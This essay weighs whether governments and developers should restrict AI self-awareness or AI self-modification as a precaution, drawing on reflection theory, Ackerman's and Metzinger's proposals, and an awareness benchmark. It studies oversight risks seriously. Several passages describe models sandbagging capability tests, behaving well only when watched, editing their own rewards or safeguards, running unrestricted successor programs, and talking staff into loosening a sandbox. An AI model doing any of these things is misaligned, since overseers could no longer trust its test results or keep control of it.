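# Self-Awareness and Self-Modification in AI: Which Should Be Restricted as a Precaution?

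## What self-awareness, self-exploration and self-modification mean in an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can hold information about itself and can also change itself. Engineers can build a system that has one of these properties without the other. A chatbot that correctly states that it is a computer program and cannot smell food has some knowledge of itself. A spam filter that adjusts its own parameters whenever a user marks a message as junk changes itself, but it holds no information about being a spam filter. Both properties worry people who study the risks of advanced AI. The question is which of them governments and developers should restrict as a precaution, before anyone has shown that the harm will occur.

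One answer is to restrict self-awareness. A system that can examine itself and work out what it is, what it can do and who is watching may already have what it needs to deceive the people in charge of it. On this view, the prohibition has to come before such a system proves dangerous, because afterwards may be too late. Part of this worry is fairly mainstream. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists situational awareness as a dangerous capability, along with deception, power seeking and autonomous replication. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use. Calling a capability dangerous is a much weaker claim than saying it should be banned.

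The rival answer is to restrict self-modification. The argument is that a system that knows itself but cannot change its own code stays roughly the system its developers tested, and is therefore far less dangerous. This draws on an older account of runaway improvement, which Salib (2026) describes and then disputes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. In that account, an AI that could improve itself would do so, because better capabilities help with almost any goal. The improved version could then improve itself again, and so on, until nobody could control the result. Salib thinks self-improvement is substantially less likely than people now assume, and also points out that humans might build a dangerous superintelligent system without any help from AI. If so, even a perfectly enforced ban on self-modification would prevent only one of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

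### Knowledge that a system can use

Self-awareness in an AI system is usable knowledge of itself, including what it is, what it can do and what state it is in. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on psychology and computer science, similarly defines awareness as a functional capacity to represent and reason about one's own states, capabilities and surroundings. It treats self-awareness as one kind of awareness, alongside metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social awareness and situational awareness. In the review, self-awareness includes a sense of agency, ownership of a body, recognising oneself, sensing one's internal bodily state, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and memory of one's own past.

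A system can have some of these kinds of self-awareness and lack others. A robot may track the position of every joint but be unable to judge the limits of its knowledge, which a chatbot with no body may do rather well. Whether a machine is self-aware therefore has no single answer in most cases, and a law that used the term without specifying which kinds it covered would be hard to apply.

The word "usable" matters in the definition. Ackerman (2025), an essay written for a course on AI governance, reviews early experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In some, the probability that a model assigned to its answer rose and fell with the chance that the answer was right. That is self-knowledge of a sort, but a researcher had to measure it from outside. Later models could state their confidence in words. Some models also passed a stricter kind of test, which tells the model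 to reply in German if it is an AI and in English otherwise, so that it can pass only by applying a fact about itself.

Ackerman's own definition is stricter. It requires recognizing oneself as an individual that continues through time, and keeping a durable record of one's preferences and goals so that one can go on pursuing them. This is a reasonable account of what self-awareness means in people. But keeping such a record requires storing something, so self-awareness in this fuller sense already involves a little self-modification, at least in memory. The two properties are therefore not quite as independent as the chatbot and the spam filter suggest.

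Defining self-awareness as usable knowledge leaves open whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. The two are easy to confuse because, as Ackerman observes, they occur together in humans, and the tests we have for consciousness in practice measure self-awareness. Li and colleagues regard machine consciousness as scientifically unresolved and prefer to study awareness, which researchers can measure. They also report the sceptical view that apparent self-awareness in a language model is only sophisticated pattern recognition. This objection matters less for precaution, because a model that reliably behaves differently under test creates a problem for the people testing it, however it works internally. The objection is stronger when the evidence for self-awareness is weak. For example, a model can repeat the sentence "I am an AI" because it was common in the training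 text, even if nothing else in the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Finding out about oneself

Self-exploration means testing or inspecting oneself to learn about oneself. The most useful way to classify it is by what the system explores.

A robot explores its body when it moves a joint and records where the limb went. A language model explores its abilities when it attempts problems to see which it can solve. An agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) explores its code when it opens the files that contain its own program. It explores its situation when it looks up the date, lists the machines on its network, or searches for signs that its task is a test. Any result the system keeps goes into its self-model, the part of its model of the world that represents the system itself.

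Exploration is one way for an AI system to acquire self-awareness, but probably not the main one for today's chatbots. A model that correctly names its developer usually learned the name from its training data or from instructions the developer placed before each conversation, not from exploring. A ban on self-exploration would therefore leave much self-awareness untouched. Exploration can also do harm even when it teaches the system nothing. For example, if an agent scans a company's network to find out where it is running, the company may reasonably object to the scan regardless of what the agent learns.

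### Reading and writing

Computer scientists had terms to distinguish self-knowledge from self-change long before chatbots. These terms came from the study of reflection, a program's capacity to treat its own workings as a subject.

In most programming languages, a program can work on its data but cannot access the interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. Brian Cantwell Smith's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), presented 3-LISP, a language in which a running program could obtain a full description of the state of its own computation, "for inspection and possible modification". The program could then resume from the altered description.

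Smith insisted that a self-description has to make a difference to the system that has it. Suppose a canoeist capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. His analysis is useless if he paddles exactly as before the next time. It would be just as useless if he couldn't remember what he was doing before he fell in. A self-description has to draw on information about the system's activity and also affect that activity.

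Pattie Maes, then at the Free University of Brussels, made this two-way link the core of her definition of a reflective system. In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, she defines it as a system that contains a representation of itself, causally connected to the system so that a change in either produces a matching change in the other. She gives the example of a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A program linked in the same way to a representation of itself can answer questions about itself and act on itself. Maes thought this was much less exotic than it sounds. Her examples include everyday software that keeps statistics on its own performance, records its own steps for debugging or decides which computation to do next, as well as learning systems that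 modify themselves.

Maes's definition combines two abilities that need to be treated separately when deciding what to restrict as a precaution. The standard terms for them are introspection and intercession. *Reflection and Open Implementations* (Tanter, 2009), a survey of the field, defines introspection as a program's ability to reason about normally hidden aspects of itself, and intercession as its ability to act on those aspects. It compares them to read and write access to a file.

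A backup program might have a settings file that limits its copying speed to 5 megabytes per second. If a user asks why last night's backup took so long, and the program reads the file and reports the limit, it is using introspection. A second version of the program also uses intercession. When a backup runs late, it changes the limit to 50, saves the file and reloads it, so the next backup runs faster. Both versions can read the same information about themselves, and the computer's owner can turn the second into the first by making the file read-only.

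Programmers routinely grant the power to inspect a program without the power to change it. A tool that displays a program's structure only has to read it, whereas a debugger reads a running program and sometimes changes what it does. Java, as Tanter described it in 2009, let programs inspect their own structure but gave them only limited power to change their own behaviour. So, at least in conventional software, engineers have permitted self-knowledge while withholding self-change for decades.

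Blocking intercession stops a system from modifying itself, but a read-only system can still act on what it reads about itself, so its behaviour can vary with its self-knowledge. Maes's *Computational reflection* discusses an example from MYCIN, an early medical program. If the program does not know whether any factor interferes with a patient's bleeding, a rule makes it conclude that none does. By checking what it knows, the program reaches a different conclusion without any change to its code. I think this effect of self-knowledge on behaviour is the main difficulty with restricting self-modification alone.

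No system can read or modify all of itself. Maes notes that a representation never contains everything about what it represents, and that some kernel of a running system must stay out of the system's own reach, or it could not keep running. The sensible question about any real machine is therefore which parts of itself it can read and which it can write.

### What a system might change

Self-modification is when a system changes its own program, weights, goals or safeguards, whether or not the change is an improvement. For example, an agent that deletes its own safety check has modified itself without getting better at anything. In a system built on a language model, the parts that can be changed range roughly from the most superficial to the most far-reaching.

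1. Its context and notes. The context is the text that the model works from, including its instructions, the conversation and the results from its tools. A deployed model adds to it with every word it produces, and many products also let the model save notes for later sessions. This is mostly just memory, but a note that tells the model to skip an approval step changes a safeguard in practice.
2. Its scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A chatbot on a company's servers normally cannot touch this. A coding agent on a user's own computer sometimes can, if its permission to edit files extends to the files that configure it.
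3. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. A deployed model normally cannot change these. It is a frozen model: using it leaves the weights as they were, and only its developer can replace them with a newly trained set.
4. Its training process, meaning the data, the scoring of answers and the code that adjusts the weights. A model in public use normally has no write access here either, though a developer may give a model such access when it employs the model on its own research.
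5. Its successor, a new AI system that an existing one helps to design or train. Customers' chatbots do not normally do this. A model at work inside an AI company may write part of the code, and if each system in turn helps to produce a more capable one, the process is recursive self-improvement.

Creating a successor is hard to classify. A system with no write access to any part of itself may still be able to write a different program without that restriction and run it elsewhere. Whether this counts as self-modification depends partly on the definition, but a rule that ignored it would miss much of what people fear from self-modification. A rule that forbade every internal change, however, would prevent a chatbot from remembering the previous sentence.

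### Four combinations

With self-modification taken to mean changes beyond ordinary memory, the two properties give four combinations.

| | Does not modify itself | Modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not self-aware | A pocket calculator | A spam filter that updates its own weights |
| Self-aware | A chatbot with frozen weights that can describe its own abilities | The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that inspects and rewrites its own program |

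The spam filter and the frozen chatbot show why the two properties should be treated separately. A ban on self-awareness would cover the chatbot but not the filter, while a ban on self-modification, read literally, would cover the filter but not the chatbot. The most informative cases for choosing between the two precautions either separate the properties in this way or blur the distinction between them. The Darwin Gödel Machine blurs it because it rewrites its scaffold while the weights of the language model inside it stay frozen. A robot that learns the shape of its own body by moving also blurs it, because the robot gains knowledge of itself only by revising its self-model, and its later movements depend on that revision.

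## The proposal to prohibit self-aware AI

Christopher Ackerman titled his April 2025 essay *Self-Aware AI: A Red Line That Should Not Be Crossed*. Unlike a safety standard, which lets a developer proceed after taking the right precautions, a red line is an outright prohibition. Ackerman's would apply to any self-aware system, even one that had never done any harm.

What the proposal would prohibit depends on how he defines self-awareness. His definition includes a sense of continuing through time, a durable record of one's goals, and knowledge of one's own mental states, characteristics, abilities and interests. Normal human adults have all of this, some other animals have it to a limited degree, and newborn babies have a primitive form of it, since they already distinguish themselves from others. Self-awareness therefore comes in degrees, and a red line has to be drawn at a particular degree.

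Most of his evidence that AI is approaching self-awareness concerns self-knowledge. Language models scored above chance, though far from perfectly, on most tests of whether they could state facts about themselves, judge their own abilities and recognise their own writing. Models did better on most of these tests if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. That training is now standard for chatbots. If it produces self-knowledge as a by-product, a prohibition would have to cover ordinary commercial products as well as the few laboratories that might try to build a self-aware machine.

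Ackerman also cites a 2023 survey in which 19% of Americans thought some AI was already sentient. Among the 75% who thought AI sentience was possible, the median guess for its arrival was 2028. He rightly treats these numbers as evidence about politics rather than about AI itself.

None of this evidence addresses the part of his definition about lasting goals. The tests found some self-knowledge in models, but they did not show that models keep preferences of their own and pursue them over time. In the September 2025 research paper *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman lists persistent, untrained goals and a consistent identity as things later experiments might test.

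The same paper sets out his safety concerns, all of which he states as possibilities. A self-aware AI might be better at hiding its intentions, and it might form its own goals and preferences. It would also have information about its internal states that nobody else had, which could make it harder to predict and therefore harder to control.

### A ban for the machines' sake

Four years earlier, *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) had proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, calls artificial consciousness "synthetic phenomenology". He wanted the ban for a different reason, to protect machines that might suffer, and his argument doesn't depend on any danger to people.

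Metzinger reasons that nobody should risk a large increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could cause such an increase, because there might one day be more of them than people, and the change might be irreversible. Science has no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he thinks it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. He treats the moratorium as provisional, since research into artificial suffering might justify lifting it before 2050 or keeping it longer. He also admits that this research could itself produce the first suffering machine.

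In his account, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has conscious experience.
2. It has a conscious self-model, so that it experiences a bad state as its own.
3. It has states that it wants to end.
4. Its experience is "transparent", which in his usage means that the system cannot recognise its model of itself as a model and so cannot distance itself from what the model contains.

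A system that fails any one of these conditions cannot suffer. Metzinger doesn't claim that meeting all four is enough.

Metzinger comes closest to Ackerman in his self-model condition. Both speak of a red line, and Metzinger draws his at the intentional creation of a conscious self, however rudimentary. But the two lines would apply to different machines. A chatbot that knows its own abilities and notices when it is being tested, but feels nothing, could raise several of Ackerman's concerns, yet Metzinger's moratorium would not cover it. Metzinger would be gravely concerned about a simple machine that suffered intensely, even if it was far too limited to deceive or threaten anyone.

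The transparency condition also suggests a remedy, which is that engineers might allow only self-models that the machine can recognise as models. The machine could still have preferences and information about itself, but it would not identify with them. Agarwal and Edelman, whom Metzinger cites, point out that this would take more computation. Even if the design prevented suffering, it would not make humans safer, because the machine would know as much about itself as before.

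*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument as unsound in its current form because of a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. It presents him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering, but he describes only a risk, allows that the number of conscious machines may stay at zero for centuries, and thinks any machine suffering could be very unlike ours. Dismissing the moratorium entirely would require showing that machines cannot suffer, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved they can.

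Metzinger's concern is easy to confuse with safety. An AI can be dangerous without being conscious, and people sometimes object to a ban on self-aware AI for this reason. A safety law that banned "conscious AI" would miss an unfeeling agent that deceives its testers, and it would require the authorities to prove that a system is conscious, which nobody knows how to do. The objection applies to any law that uses "self-aware" and "conscious" interchangeably, but not to a ban on self-awareness in the sense of usable self-knowledge.

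### Four premises

Suffering aside, the argument that self-aware AI should be prohibited to protect people needs four premises. The first two are based on Ackerman's published work, and the other two are a reconstruction of what else any such ban would need.

1. Current development is bringing AI systems close to self-awareness.
2. Self-awareness makes an AI system more dangerous to people.
3. Developers and regulators can identify self-awareness well enough to enforce a ban.
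4. The danger that a ban would avert outweighs the benefits it would give up, even though nobody has yet proved the harm.

If all four premises hold, governments should prohibit self-aware AI now. They are separate premises, so someone can accept that self-awareness is dangerous and still reject the ban because they think nobody could enforce it.

### How close the models are

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the first premise using *AwarenessBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 14,381 items. The team, which includes all four researchers who wrote the review *AI Awareness*, split the review's four kinds of awareness into 15 abilities and tested 18 language models.

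Four of the abilities make up self-awareness: knowing which questions the model can answer, recognising which actions are impossible for it, identifying its own writing, and giving stable answers about itself. In the test of the first ability, the model answers a question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if it was right and said it knew, or if it was wrong and said it did not. This is a sensible measure, but it partly rewards plain ability. A model that always says it knows and gets 90% of the questions right would score 90%, even with no sense of its limits.

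The researchers average the ability scores within each of the four kinds of awareness, then average those four results to get the overall score. Self-awareness counts for a quarter of that score, and so does social awareness, which includes questions about whether a guest behaved acceptably at a housewarming party. A high overall score therefore does not mean that a model has a strong sense of self.

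The models' total scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. More advanced models generally did better. The researchers also gave 153 of the questions to three groups of 12 people. Engineers averaged 66.7, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. On the same questions, the middle model scored 57.9 and the best model scored 66.8, which is effectively a tie with the engineers given the small group.

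The models were weakest in metacognition and self-awareness. Even the lowest-scoring group of people did 50.6% better on self-awareness than the middle model. But the evidence for that gap is thin, because Li, Xu and colleagues fully compared people with models on only one of the four self-awareness abilities. They dropped two from the human test because the questions made no sense for people, and after a pilot they fixed the human score for a third, recognising one's own writing, at 100%. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

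The result most relevant to Ackerman's argument is that, across the 18 models, those with higher overall awareness tended to have a less stable self-image. To measure stability, the researchers asked each model questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour ten times each, then squared each answer's share and added up the squares. A model that says chocolate every time scores 1, while one that says chocolate seven times and vanilla three times scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Models with higher overall awareness also tended to be worse at reporting which facts in a problem they had used to solve it.

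The ice cream test is crude, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating a stock phrase, and many models choose words with some built-in randomness, which lowers the score. Still, it is the benchmark's closest measure of Ackerman's individual that continues through time, and scores on it don't improve along with everything else. His own experiments are consistent with this. Newer models relied more on their own confidence when deciding whether to answer a question, but the effects were weak and varied with context. The first premise is reasonable if self-awareness means some usable self-knowledge, but the evidence is poor for the fuller kind in Ackerman's definition.

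### Whether self-awareness makes a system dangerous

In the review, Li and colleagues describe how self-awareness and situational awareness could lead to deception. A model that knows it is being evaluated might deliberately score badly to hide what it can do. It might also follow its developer's rules during training and drop them once it concludes that nobody is watching. An agent with access to software tools might gradually gain more permissions while appearing to follow instructions.

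In each of these cases the model needs a motive as well as knowledge. If its goals match those of its developers, knowing that it is being tested gives it no reason to behave differently. A defender of the ban could answer that self-awareness may itself create the motive. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that an AI might be self-aware enough to reflect on its aims and values, and that this reflection might change its goals. Self-awareness would then be dangerous even in a system that started out with harmless goals. A change of goals is also a form of self-modification, so someone who wants to restrict only self-modification would still have to address this possibility. But Ward found surprisingly inconclusive evidence on whether current systems meet his conditions for personhood, which include self-awareness.

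The second premise therefore holds for some systems. Self-knowledge makes deception easier for a model that already has a reason to deceive. The further claim that self-knowledge creates such a reason is so far mostly theoretical.

### Self-knowledge that makes a system safer

Too little self-knowledge is also dangerous. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls a process, overestimates its competence and doesn't ask a person to step in when it should. This could cause an accident that a more self-aware system would have avoided.

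Language models have a similar problem with facts. One study that the review describes tested models' internal knowledge and found that they could tell what they knew with over 85% accuracy, but often failed to express this in their answers and made things up. The researchers proposed a method for training models to use that self-knowledge, which a strict ban on self-aware AI might forbid. For example, if a model that helps a pharmacist check doses can tell that it is unsure about a rare drug, it can pass the question on. Without that ability, it will give a wrong dose as confidently as a right one.

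Other kinds of awareness can help too. A model that understands its role can recognise requests that fall outside it. Li and colleagues also report experiments on attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads, such as an instruction on a web page to forward the user's emails. Researchers cut the success rate of these attacks to nearly zero by making models more alert to unauthorised instructions and adding reminders to check the context before acting.

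The reviewers ask how much awareness is too much. They note that some people may want to avoid certain kinds of self-awareness or delay them until the theory is better developed. Others hold that transparency and self-criticism make AI safer and that developers should encourage both. The reviewers tentatively suggest sorting awareness by kind and assessing the risk of each. To them, "calibrative" awareness (knowing one's limits) seems largely beneficial, while "strategic" awareness (knowing how to achieve one's goals) needs careful control.

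Distinguishing good from bad self-awareness is a good reply to the claim that a ban would make AI less safe, because it would let regulators spare the useful kinds. But it works less well in practice. Suppose a model can predict which chemistry questions it will get right. It can use this self-knowledge to ask for help with the others, or to fail a dangerous-capability test convincingly by getting wrong exactly the questions it could have answered. Li and colleagues concede that good and bad awareness are hard to tell apart.

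### Where to draw the line

Li, Xu and colleagues, the AwarenessBench team, advise developers to improve other abilities without inducing a persistent self-model or human-level metacognition. They discourage training models specifically for a stable self-image or for tracking their own reasoning, and they want safety reviewers to monitor both abilities as warning signs. Where research on more self-aware models is unavoidable, they recommend small, secure experiments and no release of the resulting weights. They also want expert committees to review such projects and work with regulators on conditions that would trigger a pause. These recommendations discourage a line of research but are much less strict than Ackerman's red line.

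The proposal's main attraction is that developers would give up little if standard training already improves most abilities without producing a stable self-image. The benchmark offers some support for this. People who compared chatbots' answers rated DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B almost equally, but the two models had very different awareness scores, so general quality and awareness do not simply rise together. However, this comparison of finished models doesn't show what would happen if a developer suppressed one ability while training the others.

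The advice about tracking one's own reasoning is harder to accept. In the benchmark, a model does well on this ability if it solves a problem and then correctly lists the facts it relied on. People who supervise AI systems want them to do this, because a model that cannot report what it based a decision on is harder to check. Discouraging work on the ability could therefore make oversight worse. A stable self-image has no such obvious use for safety, so it looks like the better candidate for restriction.

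Any of these lines would be hard to apply because self-awareness is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found in their review that tests of awareness vary widely and lack common standards, and that improvement on one seldom carries over to another. A model that understands its situation and has a reason to hide this could also deliberately fail a test used to enforce a ban. The test would then be least reliable for the most dangerous systems, which are the ones regulators most want to identify.

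Defenders can reply that laws often draw lines across a gradual scale. Countries set a legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, even though not everyone just below it drives safely. But a breath test works whether or not the driver wants to pass, whereas a model might be able to manipulate a test for self-awareness. A rule about what developers do would be a closer parallel. A regulator could forbid companies from training a model to maintain a stable identity, or from giving it a memory that preserves its own goals between sessions. Inspectors could check training records and product designs without deciding whether the model is self-aware. Such rules would miss any self-awareness that arose by accident, but they would be enforceable, which a general ban on self-awareness currently is not.

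### What a ban has to be worth

Precaution means acting before proof, but it still requires some estimate of what the action would achieve. A simple version of the rule compares the expected harm that a ban prevents with the benefit it gives up:

**Prohibit if Δp × L > B**

A ban on self-aware AI is worth having if Δp × L > B, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B is the benefit that people give up because of the ban. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the ban would reduce its probability from 5% to 3%. The ban would then prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so it is worth having if people give up less than 20 units of benefit. If self-aware systems would have brought 30 units of benefit through better medicine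 and more reliable software, people would lose more from the ban than they gain.

The ban's value depends on how much it reduces the probability of disaster (Δp), however large the total risk. If half the world's developers ignored the ban, or if most of the danger came from systems that were not self-aware, the probability might fall only from 5% to 4.5%. The ban would then be worth 5 units. Losing the safety benefits of self-knowledge would also reduce Δp. If a ban prevented some deception but also produced overconfident systems that caused other disasters, Δp would be the risk it removed minus the risk it added.

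This is why a narrower rule can pass the test when a broad one fails, even though it prevents less harm:

| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Reduction in risk | Value of the reduction | Benefit given up | Worth prohibiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-knowledge of any kind | 1.5 points | 15 units | 40 units | No |
| No training for a persistent self-model | 1 point | 10 units | 3 units | Yes |

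If the broad ban instead reduced the risk by 5 points, it would be worth 50 units and would pass. People who disagree about the red line may well be disagreeing about Δp, and the formula makes that easier to see.

Lack of proof does not justify setting Δp at zero. If there is an even chance that the ban achieves nothing and an even chance that it reduces the risk by 4 points, the expected reduction is 2 points and the ban is again worth 20 units. But if L is set high enough, the same calculation can justify almost any prohibition. With a loss of a million units, a reduction of 0.003 percentage points is worth 30 units, enough to outweigh 20 units of benefit, and nobody can estimate a probability that finely. Supporters of a ban therefore need some evidence, though not proof, that self-awareness contributes to the danger.

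Metzinger's moratorium does not fit this formula well. He says that nobody can currently calculate the risk of artificial suffering, so he gives no value for Δp. He also gives preventing suffering priority over increasing happiness, so lost benefits count for less. His moratorium has an end date and could end sooner if new evidence justified it, and a safety ban could be designed the same way. A temporary ban gives up benefits only while it lasts, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

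The value of a ban on self-awareness also depends on which other restrictions are already in place. Suppose a rule preventing AI systems from changing their own goals and safeguards had already cut the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 2%. If a ban on self-awareness then reduced it only to 1.5%, the ban would be worth 5 units instead of 20, which would remove much of the case for it.

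## The proposal to permit self-awareness and forbid self-modification

Under the rival proposal, an AI system may learn anything about itself and may write code, but it may not replace any part of itself with that code. People were making this case in online discussions of AI risk well before today's chatbots existed. Many of them started out puzzled that anyone would want an AI to modify itself. A program that rewrites itself is hard to reason about. It will probably break if it does so clumsily, and a malicious program can remove the safety features its designers gave it.

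### What the rule would forbid

One workable definition of a ban on self-modification has two parts. The AI cannot make arbitrary changes to its own source code, and it cannot make its behaviour identical to that of an arbitrary program. The second part is necessary because a program can behave in a completely new way while its code stays the same. Suppose a program reads instructions from a file and carries them out. If it can also write to that file, it can turn itself from a chess player into a virus without changing its own code.

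An AI could write improvements to its own code without being able to install them. Suppose it has three components: one that answers questions, a database that stores its beliefs, and one that picks an action from a list of options. An engineer asks how the first component could run faster, and the AI writes the improved code and stores it in the database. It cannot install the code because the list contains no action that would change its code, or change its beliefs in ways the designers have not approved. The engineer can still install it. The designers have restricted only what the AI can do, so it could know every line of its own program.

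A softer version of the rule lets the AI change much of itself but forbids changes to certain parts. The rules that reward the AI for its actions are an obvious candidate for this protection. Supporters compare an AI that edits its own reward to a person who takes addictive drugs, which act directly on the brain's reward system and can crowd out everything else in that person's life. A penalty for tampering would not be enough, because an AI that could edit the reward rules could also delete the penalty. The AI therefore has to be denied permission to edit those rules at all.

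*Thinking Machines*, a design for an AI built around a language model, applies the softer version. The AI keeps a database of beliefs. If it finds that its language model holds wrong or outdated beliefs, it may retrain the model on the database. If it notices a pattern in its mistakes, it may train itself to behave differently in the context where they occur. A "boss" language model must approve every such change, and only humans may modify the boss. This exception is meant to prevent a "death spiral", in which each change makes the AI more inclined to change further in the same direction.

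Suppose an assistant trains itself to be slightly less cautious because users complained about its warnings. If the same training also makes it less cautious about approving changes, each further reduction will pass more easily than the last. A fixed boss applies the same standard to the tenth change as to the first. But it can still make mistakes, and it must judge each proposal partly on information from a system that has already changed. If the database wrongly records that users never come to harm when the assistant skips its warnings, the boss may approve a bad change without lowering its standard.

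### Why a fixed program might be safer

The first reason to forbid self-modification is to keep test results valid. While a language model's weights are frozen, the probability of each possible reply to a given text stays the same. Suppose testers send the model 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind that users will send, and none of the replies is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous replies were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. If the model then changes its own weights, their result applies to a version that is no longer in use.

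However, freezing the weights fixes the function but not its input. The calculation works only if the model treats test requests like any others. A model that recognises tests, and has some reason to behave well in them, could give 3,000 safe replies and then behave differently with users without any change to its weights. The proposal permits this sort of self-knowledge, so its first argument is weakest for the systems that know most about their situation.

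The second reason is that safeguards stay in place. If a program must ask a person before it spends money, and it cannot edit the part that makes it ask, it can avoid the check only by finding a way around it. This holds whatever the program knows, even if it can read the safeguard, understand why its designers added it and predict when it will apply.

Supporters also hope to prevent a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Whether the cycle runs away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first makes the AI 10 points better on some scale, and each later one is half the size of the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., which never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the previous one, the total grows without limit. If the AI cannot make even the first change, nobody has to know which case is real, and this is the best precautionary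 argument for the rule.

An AI that is forbidden to modify itself cannot fix the bugs it finds, though it can report them to a person who can. This is one reason to allow self-awareness, since a system that knew nothing about its own workings would write useless bug reports. Critics reply that the AI may have too many bugs for people to fix by hand. Supporters doubt that a program with so many bugs could repair itself without adding new ones. Such a program is possible, because a system could program very well and still have serious faults elsewhere, such as in its medical knowledge. But even then it could write the repairs and leave a person to install them.

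A fixed program could also improve by getting better data. Its designers might let it build a database of useful ways to reason, restricted to approved kinds. One acceptable method might be to estimate the probability of a claim and, if it is at least 90%, work out what follows from the claim. A method that simply set the probability of some claim to zero would not qualify. Some critics think such a database would be too limited to make an AI highly intelligent, while others think it would be so flexible that the AI could use it to become almost any program.

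### The cake and the puppy

A thought experiment from these discussions shows why people disagree about whether a safeguard can supervise self-modification. An AI controls a robot arm inside a box that holds ingredients and tools for baking cakes, and a large red button that kills a puppy. The designers want good cakes, but they care more about keeping the puppy alive, so they add a safety module that vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The module also vetoes any plan whose effects it cannot predict. For example, the arm may not throw a spoon at the wall, because the spoon might bounce onto the button. We assume the module has no bugs.

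The puppy seems fairly safe, but the cakes are poor, and ordinary training does not improve them much. Somebody suggests letting the AI edit a copy of its own code and eventually replace the whole program with the edited version. The AI may change anything, including the safety module, as long as the safety module still approves each edit.

Suppose the AI proposes to replace bubble sort, a method of sorting lists, with a faster method called merge sort. For a list of 1,000 items, bubble sort can need about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000. The edit has nothing to do with the button, and any programmer would approve it. But the designers built the module to predict where an arm and some spoons will go, and it now has to predict everything the new program will ever do with the arm. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever press the button,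 so a module that vetoes whatever it cannot predict will probably veto the new sorting method. The puppy would then survive, but the AI could not improve in any way that matters.

The designers could make the module more permissive, but then it might approve an edit that lets the AI bypass it. It would be better to require the AI to prove that an edit is safe. Existing software can check mathematical proofs and reject invalid ones, and a similar checker could accept a new sorting method if the AI proved that it always gives the same result as the old one. This works for small, well-defined changes. Proving that a new way of planning recipes is harmless would be much harder, because there is no exact definition of "harmless" for the checker to use.

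The thought experiment modestly supports the restriction. If the designers never give the AI the ability to edit its code, they can keep a safety module that only has to model arms and buttons, and they can install merge sort themselves. Improvements come more slowly, because each one has to wait for a human programmer. The designers also lose any improvement that no human programmer can understand well enough to approve. Such improvements may be the most valuable, but they are surely also the most dangerous.

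### Running a different program

The most direct objection is that an AI can get around a ban on self-modification by writing a less restricted program, running it and then shutting itself down.

Supporters reply that being able to write a program does not give an AI permission to run it. A web page's code could in principle describe a new web browser, but the page cannot replace the browser on your computer because the browser does not let pages start other programs. An AI could run under similar limits, and its designers would have to choose to loosen them.

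Critics then point out that the AI could simulate the new program, working out step by step what it would do, and then do the same. This would be slower than real self-modification but would lead to much the same trouble. One answer is to control the AI's inputs and outputs. If a researcher wants the AI's estimate of the probability that a conjecture is true, the software could read the number directly from the AI's database of beliefs, so that the AI never chooses its reply. Even if the AI simulated a liar, the researcher would still see its real belief. This assumes that the AI cannot tamper with its beliefs and that people can read the form they are stored in. The second assumption fails for current language models, whose knowledge is spread over billions of weights.

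An AI confined to a sandbox (a closed environment in which a program can run but cannot affect the rest of the computer) might also escape by convincing an employee to change the permissions, without finding a flaw in the sandbox. Web pages already persuade users to install harmful programs, usually by imitating something trustworthy. Supporters suggest training staff to distrust the AI's output, or even not to look at it, but an AI is of little use if nobody looks at its output.

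The reply about permissions is still a good one for a system that really lacks them, such as a customer-service chatbot that can only send text and so cannot start another program. It is weak for a coding agent, which has to run the programs it writes in order to test them. A rule that protected only the coding agent's own files would not answer the objection. The rule would also have to limit which programs the agent can start, where they run and whether they keep running after the task ends.

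### Learning and remembering

Another objection is that an AI modifies itself whenever it learns. If a delivery robot discovers that a bridge is closed, it will take a different route tomorrow, so the discovery has changed its behaviour. On this view, even making a promise counts as self-modification if the AI will act differently because of it.

Some critics go further and claim that no system could be generally intelligent without changing the way it thinks. They argue that it would have to write new procedures, store them and use them later, and that each new procedure might interact unpredictably with all the others. To these critics, an AI without self-modification is like a nuclear programme without fissionable material. Supporters reply that some reactors keep their fuel sealed in graphite, and that a designer could likewise let an AI modify itself in a contained way without giving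 it free access to its own code.

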